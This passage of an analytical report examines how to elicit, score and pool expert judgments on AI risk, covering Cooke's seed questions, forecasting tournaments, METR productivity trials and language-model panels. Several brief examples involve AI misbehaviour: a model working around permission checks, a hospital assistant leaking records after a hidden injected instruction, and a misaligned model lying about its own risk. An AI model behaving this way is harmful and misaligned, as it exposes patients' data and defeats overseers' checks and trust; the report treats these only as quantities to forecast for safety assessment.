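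The guarantee of honesty also holds only on average over many questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights encourage experts to be honest on each question separately. With ten seeds, they may not. An expert who knows almost nothing can force counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 by giving absurdly high values on one question, absurdly low values on another, and enormous, lopsided ranges on the other eight. The trick would probably fail in practice, because her information score would be low and any analyst reading her answers would notice.

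### How experts and pools have done

Most experts do badly on this test. Only 87 of the 320 experts in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, which ran from 2006 to March 2015, had an accuracy score above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. Cooke and colleagues later extended the collection to 530 experts in 49 studies, and about three-quarters still did not score above 0.05. These were established specialists answering questions about their own fields, such as volcanoes, haemophilia and airport safety. AI specialists might do better, but it isn't safe to assume they would.

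Pooling experts' ranges corrects much of their overconfidence. Hanea and Nane rescored 74 studies, with one equally weighted and two performance-weighted pools for each, and only 6.7% of the pools scored below 0.05. When experts give narrow ranges in different places, the pooled range covers them all and is more likely to contain the true value. However, an equally weighted pool can be too wide to be very useful.

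Weighting experts unequally can improve a pool's accuracy score, as it did in a study of the Great Lakes described by Colson and Cooke. Nine experts estimated the damage done by invasive species that had arrived on ocean-going ships. They also answered thirteen seed questions about catches, spending and costs in 2006, which official reports later revealed. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. The equally weighted pool scored 0.044. The performance-weighted pool included only two of the nine experts, with weights of 65% and 35%, and scored 0.93. The two pools had similar medians for the damage, but the equally weighted pool's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

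In the Delft database, the performance-weighted pool beat both the equally weighted pool and the best single expert in 27 of 45 panels. In another 15 it was identical to the best expert, and the equally weighted pool did best in only one. But all these scores come from the same seed questions used to set the weights, which favours performance weighting.

Clemen therefore tested the method on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and scored the pool on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke says that he checked these numbers and found them correct, but that the test is biased. For example, removing one of the three questions where the truth fell below Ben's range raises his accuracy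 score from 0.014 to 0.063. Ben therefore gains weight just when the pool is scored on a question he got wrong, and the same happens to every expert with too many misses.

Later tests held out more questions at once. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, scored the pools on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the higher combined score (accuracy times information) in 42 of 49 studies. Cooke very roughly attributes the gap between Clemen's result and the newer ones to the bias, although the newer tests also cover different studies.

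On the unseen questions, the equally weighted pools had an average accuracy score of 0.54 and the performance-weighted pools 0.43, where a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. Performance weighting still had the higher combined score because its ranges were narrower. A reader who is mainly worried about a bad outcome outside the stated range might therefore reasonably prefer equal weights. Performance weighting roughly doubled the combined score on panels whose best expert had an accuracy score above 0.5, but raised it by only about a fifth on other panels.

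The tests also don't show that any particular set of weights is right. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, and there are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 cases, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. Cooke and colleagues accept that the evidence validates the method of weighting rather than a specific set of weights. In an AI panel of similar size, changing a few seed questions could probably shift most of the weight to a different expert.

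Performance weighting also seems to help readers who want only a best estimate. On 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues compared the usual practice of averaging the experts' medians with taking the median of a pooled distribution. The errors from averaging were typically 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those from the equally weighted pool. They call these improvements of 65% and 46%, but relative to the errors from averaging, the reductions are about 39% and 32%. Performance weights therefore cut the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights. An earlier draft, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), had ratios of 1.58 and 1.29, which imply a cut of about 18%. In both versions, most of the gain comes from asking experts for ranges and pooling the whole distributions, which a developer can do without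 seed questions.

So the critics are partly right that equal weights do nearly as well, at least for best estimates. Most of the favourable evidence also comes from Cooke and his collaborators, though the raw data are public. Cooke sets aside several other teams' tests, which gave uneven results, because their software did not reproduce the standard program's scores. Cooke and Goossens themselves see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the resulting pool has an acceptable accuracy score. But an analyst can't check that score without seed questions, so a panel that weights everyone equally still needs them.

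### Whether skill on seeds carries over to targets

Clemen's main worry was that experts who do well on seed questions may not do well on the target questions. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. Even a perfect test on seed questions wouldn't settle it, and splitting the seeds into two groups can't either, since neither group contains target questions.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts are just luck by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per panel. If they were, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, which luck would produce in two or three studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.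 This is good evidence that some people are consistently better at judging their own uncertainty across the questions in one sitting, but it doesn't show that they would also be better on a different subject.

Direct evidence is scarce because people consult experts when they can't get the answer any other way. According to Colson and Cooke, analysts later learned the answers to the target questions in only two of the 45 Delft panels. In one, five employees of a property investor forecast office rents. The seeds were published rent indices for Dutch cities, and the targets were the rents of the firm's own buildings, which became known a year later. Performance weighting had put all the weight on one portfolio manager. Over all 31 seeds and targets, his accuracy score was 0.82 and the equally weighted pool's was 0.005, though Cooke and Goossens note that the equally weighted medians were slightly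 closer to the truth. This is encouraging, but city rents and the rents of buildings in those cities are about as similar as seeds and targets can be.

Seed questions worked less well in a study of space debris. The target questions asked how much debris would be in orbit over the next ten years, and the seeds asked how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens judge the seeds unsuccessful because they required knowledge the experts didn't have. In another study, traders forecast the opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange and scored very well, but they did no better than a simple historical average. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an expert knows more than anyone could learn from past figures.

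### Seed questions for AI risk

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by subject and by date. The best are predictions about the same subject as the target questions, and the last resort is questions about the past in a neighbouring subject. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds for a panel with up to 35 target questions. Trivia questions are no use as seeds, because skill at them doesn't predict skill in the expert's own field. Colson and Cooke give the example of the population of Venice, which experts estimate no better than anyone else.

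Hanea and Nane also want seeds and targets to have the same format, which is difficult for AI risk. All the major applications of the classical model concern quantities such as counts, costs and percentages. But "the probability of a major attack in 2027" is the probability of a single event, and scoring experts on single events takes many more seeds. A developer can avoid this problem by asking experts about the factors in a risk model, such as the number of attacks a year or the share that succeed, and calculating the probability from their answers. The seeds can then be quantities of the same sort.

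Unpublished results of uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, would probably provide the most relevant seed questions for misuse. Suppose a laboratory gives 50 novices a model and another 50 only a search engine, and counts how many in each group complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. The panel estimates both counts before the laboratory publishes them. However, if the developer paid for the trial, its staff may have heard the results. They would then give narrow, accurate ranges and receive most of the weight. Their 2% would count for far more than the outsiders' 8% because they had seen the answers, and the scoring would introduce the bias it was supposed to remove. Trials that the developer neither funded nor ran are much safer, as long as the laboratory keeps its results sealed until everyone has answered.

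Scores on evaluations that a developer is about to run are easier to get and more plentiful. The panel could, for example, predict what share of a set of software flaws the next model will exploit within a fixed budget. An outside body should hold the predictions and the exact test settings, since the developer could otherwise change the answer by giving the model more attempts. The panel's accuracy also has to be compared with that of a simple extrapolation from earlier models, or the panel may repeat the stock traders' result. Ten scores for one model aren't ten independent questions, because an expert may guess too low on all of them if the model is more capable than expected. In a Dutch study of flood defences, Cooke and Goossens counted 47 seeds as only 10 when comparing scores with other studies, because several measurements tested the same assessment. Asking about different models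 and different kinds of ability would reduce this overlap. These questions are weaker on relevance, because experts often disagree most about the step from a test score to real harm.

Incident counts are closer to real harm. The panel might predict how many ransomware attacks on small companies the police in a given country will record next quarter, or how many times per million responses a developer's monitors will catch its model working around a permission check. Nobody can leak next quarter's police figures, but staff who watch the monitors every day have a large advantage on the permission checks. Counts also depend on the source and its counting rule, so the question has to name both. A new reporting law, for example, could double the recorded attacks without any increase in crime. Experts who know computers but not police statistics may also do poorly for reasons that have little to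 do with AI.

Questions about the past are easier to find, but anyone on the panel may have already read the answer. Such questions would be particularly poor tests of the language model SaferAI used to simulate experts, because the answers could be in its training data.

A panel that stays together can build up its score gradually. If it answers five new seeds with each release, it will have answered fifteen after three releases, and the developer won't have to find them all in the weeks before a launch. Cooke and Goossens report that most of their studies took one to three months of one person's work, including finding the seeds. The experts generally liked being scored, though clients had often warned that they would refuse to be marked like schoolchildren.

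None of these seed questions is about anything close to a catastrophe. The Great Lakes experts also estimated something unobservable, what the fisheries would have been like without the invaders, but their seed questions were about the same fisheries. An attack that kills thousands is much further removed from an uplift trial, because it also depends on the attackers' motives, their luck and the authorities' response. Separate seed questions for each factor would show where the panel has been tested. A biologist's good score on laboratory trials supports her estimate of how much a model helps with laboratory work, but gives little or no support to her estimate of how many groups would want to use it.

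Fifteen seed questions also can't test the extreme quantiles that matter most for catastrophes, just as a record without disasters can't show that forecasts of rare disasters are calibrated. Even a tenfold error in a 1-in-1,000 chance would take hundreds of seed questions to detect reliably. A developer that reports its experts' scores should therefore say that the scores cover only the range from the 5% to the 95% value, and warn readers who need the 99.9% value that nobody has checked that part of the experts' judgment.

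## How judges of AI risk did when the answer became known

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament in which 169 people forecast answers to questions ranging from the price of hydrogen to the chance of an existential catastrophe. Some were specialists in the subject of a question, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have answers so far. Four of the 38 concerned AI, and both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

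| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there is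 no good evidence that it beat the trend line. FRI points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suited the algorithms. Still, a developer that publishes its experts' forecast of a test score should put the trend line beside it.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel, LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began asking for monthly forecasts in 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September of that year. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. FRI released its report in November 2025, so nobody can adjust those forecasts now, but the outcome of a single question can't show whether a panel is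 calibrated. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* introduces the fourth round, which was about AI's effect on AI research. The outcomes of that round's questions, once known, will be more relevant to risk reports.

### Biologists and the laboratory trial

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked biosecurity and biology experts how AI might change the risk of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting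 laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match that team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

The experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about a capability that they thought would multiply the risk by five. A reader who had both figures and the condition could have raised her estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% the day the news about o3 came out, while a reader who had only the 0.3% would have had no reason to revise it.

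It's less clear whether she should have. FRI later asked another panel about a similar disaster in 2028, this time defined as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, although o3 had met the condition months earlier. The panels had different members, which may partly explain why the median didn't rise. People may also exaggerate how much a capability matters when a question singles it out. Either way, a forecast that "if X happens, the risk will be Y" needs to be checked after X happens, like any other forecast.

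The members of the later panel also predicted the result of an experiment, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and the others to use both the internet and the language models of summer 2025. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks.

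| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The success rate with AI corresponds to about 4 people out of 77, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%, but it is very unlikely to be 27%. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy. The result also applies only to mid-2025 models, and newer ones may help novices much more.

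Experts on biological risk expected AI to match virologists on a test years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Because these errors run in opposite directions, they may partly cancel in a risk model that multiplies factors, but a reader who uses only one factor from the model gets the full error in that factor.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

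METR tested whether people can judge how much AI speeds up their own work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but even after finishing, they believed it had saved them 20%. Outsiders' predictions were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine learning experts predicting 38%.

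The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they could not tell whether AI was helping. Seed questions can therefore mislead even when they are closely related to the question of interest. A panel that scored well on task lengths would seem qualified to judge AI's effect on the same tasks, but it would have got the direction of that effect wrong.

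These results are old by AI standards, and METR has had trouble updating them. It started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for programmers from the first trial (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

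A newer design gives every participant AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

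People's own estimates of how much AI helps them have meanwhile grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because AI can lead people to take on quick tasks of little value, such as building an interactive dashboard nobody needs. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

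### What this means for staff surveys

Anthropic relied on its staff's opinions when it concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. If staff overrate AI, as METR's programmers did, their bias would make such a survey more cautious. People who overrate a model and still say it can't do a colleague's job are probably right. METR's trial therefore slightly supports Anthropic's conclusion.

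But nobody knows whether the bias is still in the same direction. Many of the programmers in early 2025 were new to the tools they were using, and the obvious way to repeat the measurement has become impractical. Staff at a developer also have a stake in the answer, unlike METR's programmers. So an analyst can't simply subtract the 2025 gap of about 40 percentage points from what staff say today.

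METR recommends that developers ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or people who study productivity instead of individual researchers. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and about 130 for Mythos. A larger poll doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares, as in 2025, when the programmers and both groups of outside experts all erred in the same direction. A developer could look for shared mistakes by running something like METR's pilot on its own research tasks and having staff predict the result first. If they expect the new model to be three times as fast as the old one and it turns out to be 1.8 times as fast, readers will know roughly how much to discount the next survey's estimates.

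### Language models as the panel

Human panels take months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried replacing the people with language models. They gave a model a question, the evidence and a persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and asked for an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. Five personas answered separately. A mediator model then summarised the estimates and main arguments without attribution, and each persona revised its answer. The panel's estimate was usually the mean or median of the revised answers. With GPT-5.1, answering SaferAI's ransomware questions took about 11 minutes and cost $11.

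Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy on three benchmarks of hacking ability: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. They hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates with descriptions of all the agents, and asked for the missing number. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing from the other agents' average gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Memorised results don't explain this accuracy, because the models were off by 13 to 19 points when asked to recall Cybench scores with no other results to go on.

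The correlations between estimates and true rates, from 0.91 to 0.98, make the panels look slightly better than they were. On BountyBench, much of the correlation comes from knowing that AI agents are better at patching flaws than at finding them, and within one type of task it falls to about 0.71. The tests used a single round of answers, so they don't measure the effect of the discussion. The plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A hospital might use such a panel for a best guess, but it shouldn't use one for the 95% quantile.

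Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that human experts had done. In the first, experts estimated how likely someone with AI help was to develop working malware. GPT-5.1's answers differed from one human panel's by 5 percentage points on average, whereas two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The second concerned the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were around 65 mm, about half of the human median of 120 mm. The third repeated the questions that SaferAI had put to its nine cybersecurity experts, and here the panels' medians for the most capable AI were far apart on quantities with no ceiling:

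| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attacks each year (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Both models mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, and their stated reasons don't explain why one forecast 19 times as many attacks as the other.

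A misunderstanding about ransoms shows the method's weakness and its main advantage. SaferAI's worksheet gave an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The human experts started from $550,000, as intended, but four of the five personas on each model's panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The one Opus persona that had read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that it was an outlier, so discussion made the panel's estimates worse. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning and reworded the question. Few analysts could reconvene nine cybersecurity experts to answer a reworded question, but Lorenz and Fritz could run the personas again, and every persona then started within 6% of $550,000.

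Five personas on one model also provide much less independent information than five experts. After discussion, different personas on the same model differed by an average of only 0.5 percentage points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.4 points. A narrow spread within one model's panel is therefore not evidence that the answer is certain. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the first-round spread and at disagreement between models.

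### Agreement is not empirical control

Cooke's principle of empirical control requires checking judgments against facts. The benchmark tests do this, at least for questions that a panel can answer by interpolating between published scores. Comparisons with human panels do not meet the requirement, because nobody knows whether the humans were right. A language model that agreed perfectly with the virologists would have predicted that 40% of novices with AI would succeed, and would have been equally wrong. Language models also learn from what experts write, so a model's agreement with experts is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separately recruited panels. Comparing models with experts is mostly useful for finding questions that one side has misread.

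A better test would be to ask model panels questions like those about Active Site's trial before the results are out, and score their answers alongside people's.

A developer's own model might favour the developer when judging its risk. In the cybersecurity studies, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 tended to give higher estimates than OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but neither was judging its maker, so the difference is weak evidence about favouritism. A more immediate worry is that the developer could pick whichever model gives the lowest figure, or rerun an $11 panel until it liked the answer. And if the question is whether a model is secretly misaligned, that model's own estimate is very weak evidence, because a misaligned model might lie.

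Hiding which company's model is under assessment may keep the name from influencing the estimates, but it may also make them too inaccurate to use. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, the panels' estimates on Cybench and CyberGym were no better than noise. An analyst could instead present the same evidence twice, with the developers' names swapped, and see whether the estimates change. The developer should also include rivals' models, fix the wording and the number of runs in advance, and publish every run.

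### From next year's models to rare catastrophes

Nearly all these checks concern what AI could do within a few years. FRI had hoped they would also show whose views on catastrophe to trust, but in the 2022 tournament people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. Giving the most accurate forecasters extra weight would therefore hardly have changed the group's estimate, and so far their accuracy gives little reason to prefer their views on catastrophe.

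The epidemic forecasts are similar. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasters gave probabilities from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 who had predicted the laboratory trial best had a median of 0.18%, close to the overall median of 0.3%. When 65 forecasters answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, and people can converge on a wrong answer.

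Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, because the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

Outsiders can check sooner whether forecasters respond to evidence as they said they would. Parry and colleagues asked how the risk estimate would change if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median answer was a rise to 0.7%. A developer could make the same kind of commitment before an important test. If its estimate didn't change once the result came in, the developer would have to explain why.

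### A track record for the authors

Developers have left few estimates that anyone can score. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher some of whose colleagues disagree with the analysis, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model gives

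researcher output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times the old level.

Kwa notes that the two figures can both be right. Progress depends on computing power as well as researcher output. Under one estimate of how much computing power matters, 2.83 times the researcher output means only 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77 times the progress. AI may also write longer code for the same job, which would lower both numbers.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question at Anthropic. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, but this range reflects different ways of analysing the benchmarks and isn't a 90% range. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration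 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

None of this shows whether Anthropic was right in April, since the pace may have changed by October. If Anthropic had put the factor at 1.3 in April and predicted that METR would find between 1.2 and 1.7 in October, METR's estimate of about 2 would have counted as a miss, and readers would have learned something about Anthropic's judgment.

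A risk report could include a table of such forecasts from earlier reports. Two invented entries show what it might look like:

| Forecast from the previous report | Staff median and 90% range | Trend line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a fixed set of software flaws that the next model exploits | 40% (30–55%) | 52% | 61% |
| Permission checks bypassed per million responses next quarter | 80 (40–200) | 100 | 95 |

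The staff underestimated the model's hacking ability, and the trend line was more accurate on both questions. With only two forecasts, this could be bad luck. If there were 20 independent forecasts and only 13 of the ranges contained the result, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated author would do that badly only about once in 400 times.

The record has to include every forecast, so an outside body should receive the list before the results exist. Developers can also affect the outcomes they forecast. A team that predicts 80 bypassed checks may tighten a filter halfway through the quarter, so the report should say what safeguards the forecast assumed and whether they changed. The same table should include outsiders' forecasts where available.

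Some old judgments could be included even though they weren't meant as forecasts. In February 2026, 16 Anthropic staff answered a question about what Opus 4.6 could do within three months, a period that ended in May. Anthropic could report whether anyone built the extra tooling the staff were asked to imagine, and how close the model then came to doing a researcher's job. The result column would be blank for the probability of a catastrophe, and the report should say so next to the estimate.

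## Combining judgments without hiding disagreement or ignorance

Suppose two experts, Clara and David, estimate the chance that a hidden instruction will make a hospital's AI model leak patient records within a year. Clara says 0.1% and David says 25%. The hospital has the same 5% threshold as before, so it should disconnect the records if it believes David but not if it believes Clara. Experts on AI sometimes disagree this much. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%.

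The simplest way to combine the two estimates is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights it gives about 12.6%. The logarithmic pool instead averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). With equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Clara's odds are 1 to 999 and David's are 1 to 3, so

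pooled odds = √(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 0.0183,

which is a probability of about 1.8%.

The hospital should pay for protection at 12.6% but not at 1.8%. Both figures come from the same answers by Clara and David, so whoever picked the formula in effect made the hospital's decision. Weights based on seed questions would change both figures, but the analyst would still have to pick a formula.

### What each formula keeps and loses

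Very low probabilities influence the logarithmic pool much more than the linear pool. If Clara said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the linear pool would barely move, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.8% to 0.06%. If she said 0%, the logarithmic pool would be 0% whatever David thought. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this sensitivity may be why logarithmic pooling has typically beaten linear pooling on real-world data. But those comparisons can only be made on questions whose answers became known. Nobody has shown that experts on AI catastrophes can tell 0.1% from 0.0001%, and the logarithmic pool depends heavily on the difference.

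*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the logarithmic pool as averaging the experts' evidence. That makes sense if Clara and David have seen the same evidence and weigh it differently. If they both started from 50% and then saw completely separate evidence, the analyst should instead add up the evidence by multiplying their odds, which gives 0.03%, lower than either estimate. If they both started from 1% instead, David must have seen strong evidence that a leak was coming, and the combined figure is 3.2%. An analyst who doesn't know where the experts started and what evidence they share can't tell which figure is right.

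*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that each formula is also inconsistent in its own way. The logarithmic pool can change when the analyst merges categories. This example applies figures from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* to leaks. One expert gives 60% to no leak, 36% to a leak through a hidden instruction and 4% to a leak through some other flaw, and a colleague gives 75%, 5% and 20%. Pooling the three categories logarithmically gives 75%, 15% and 10%, so the chance of a leak is 25%. If the analyst first adds up each expert's chance of a leak (40% and 25%) and then pools logarithmically, she gets 32%. The linear pool gives 32.5% both ways.

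When new evidence arrives, the linear pool gives different results depending on whether the update comes before or after pooling. Suppose a test result is four times as likely if a leak is coming as if it isn't. Clara's estimate should rise to 0.4% and David's to 57%, which average 29%. But a hospital that has only the linear pool of 12.6% and updates that gets 36%. The logarithmic pool gives 6.8% whether the update comes before or after pooling, a property called external Bayesianity. A hospital that wants to update a published figure with its own tests therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool, while a regulator adding up several kinds of harm has a reason to prefer the linear one. No formula has both properties unless it copies one expert. The statistician Dennis Lindley objected to judging pools by such properties because a pool isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave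 like one. That is true, but a hospital that acts on the pool is using it as its own belief.

For quantities, an analyst can also average the experts' quantiles. Ana and Ben estimated how many of 1,000 hidden-instruction attacks a model would obey. Ana's 5%, 50% and 95% values were 10, 30 and 60, and Ben's were 110, 120 and 140. Averaging these gives a median of 75 and a 90% range of 60 to 100, while the equally weighted linear pool has a median of 83 and a 90% range of 12 to 138. Both methods give the same mean, so a reader who needs only the mean can use either. But Ana and Ben both think a number between 60 and 100 is very unlikely, and someone who used the averaged quantiles to prepare for a bad case would plan for 100 successful attacks instead of 138. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the difference with two bell curves. Their linear pool can have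 two humps, which makes the disagreement visible, while averaging their quantiles always produces a single bell curve.

Researchers disagree about whether to average experts' probabilities (the linear pool) or their quantiles. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide, but that it can suit overconfident ones. Averaging quantiles gives a narrower result, which is too narrow if the experts were overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites studies that favour quantile averaging overall. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that others advise against quantile averaging, and suggests testing which method works better in each application. AI risk panels have few outcomes to test this on. Since about three-quarters of the experts in Cooke's studies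 failed the calibration test, mostly through overconfidence, the linear pool seems the safer default for ranges.

### Finding out where the experts disagree

The hospital can do better than choosing between 12.6% and 1.8% if it knows how Clara and David reached their estimates. Suppose they used the same three factors.

| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers target the hospital | 50% | 80% |
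| The model obeys a hidden instruction, if they do | 2% | 50% |
| The hospital's own checks miss the leak, if it obeys | 10% | 62.5% |
| Leak within a year | 0.1% | 25% |

David's estimate is 250 times Clara's. A factor of 25 comes from their disagreement about the model, which the hospital can't easily settle, but it can test how many leaks its own checks miss. If the checks miss only 10%, David's estimate falls to 4%, and the hospital should leave its records connected even if he is right about everything else. The hospital could not have worked this out from either pooled estimate.

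The table also shows that the result depends on when the analyst pools the judgments. Averaging Clara's and David's answers for each factor and then multiplying the averages gives 6.1%, about half the 12.6% from averaging their final estimates, because David is more pessimistic than Clara about every factor.

Individual answers can also help readers judge the experts. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes someone who wants two professors' opinions but suspects that many professors are eccentric, so he also asks them how likely it is that Richard Nixon was an extraterrestrial. He plans to ignore anyone who gives a probability above zero. If he receives only the linear pool of their answers to his main question, he can't exclude an eccentric professor's answer. Similarly, a hospital that received only a pool couldn't exclude the answer of a panel member who had badly misread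 the question.

The study with the sceptical and concerned groups shows how much an organiser can publish. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people from each side to find out what drove their disagreement. Its *adversarial-collab* repository contains each participant's forecasts under an alias, including how the risk would change with the answer to each "crux", a question that might change people's minds. Lohn describes some of their reasons. The concerned group was swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, and was readier to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. A reader who distrusts long theoretical arguments can give the concerned group's forecasts less weight, which she couldn't do if she had only the average of all 22 forecasts.

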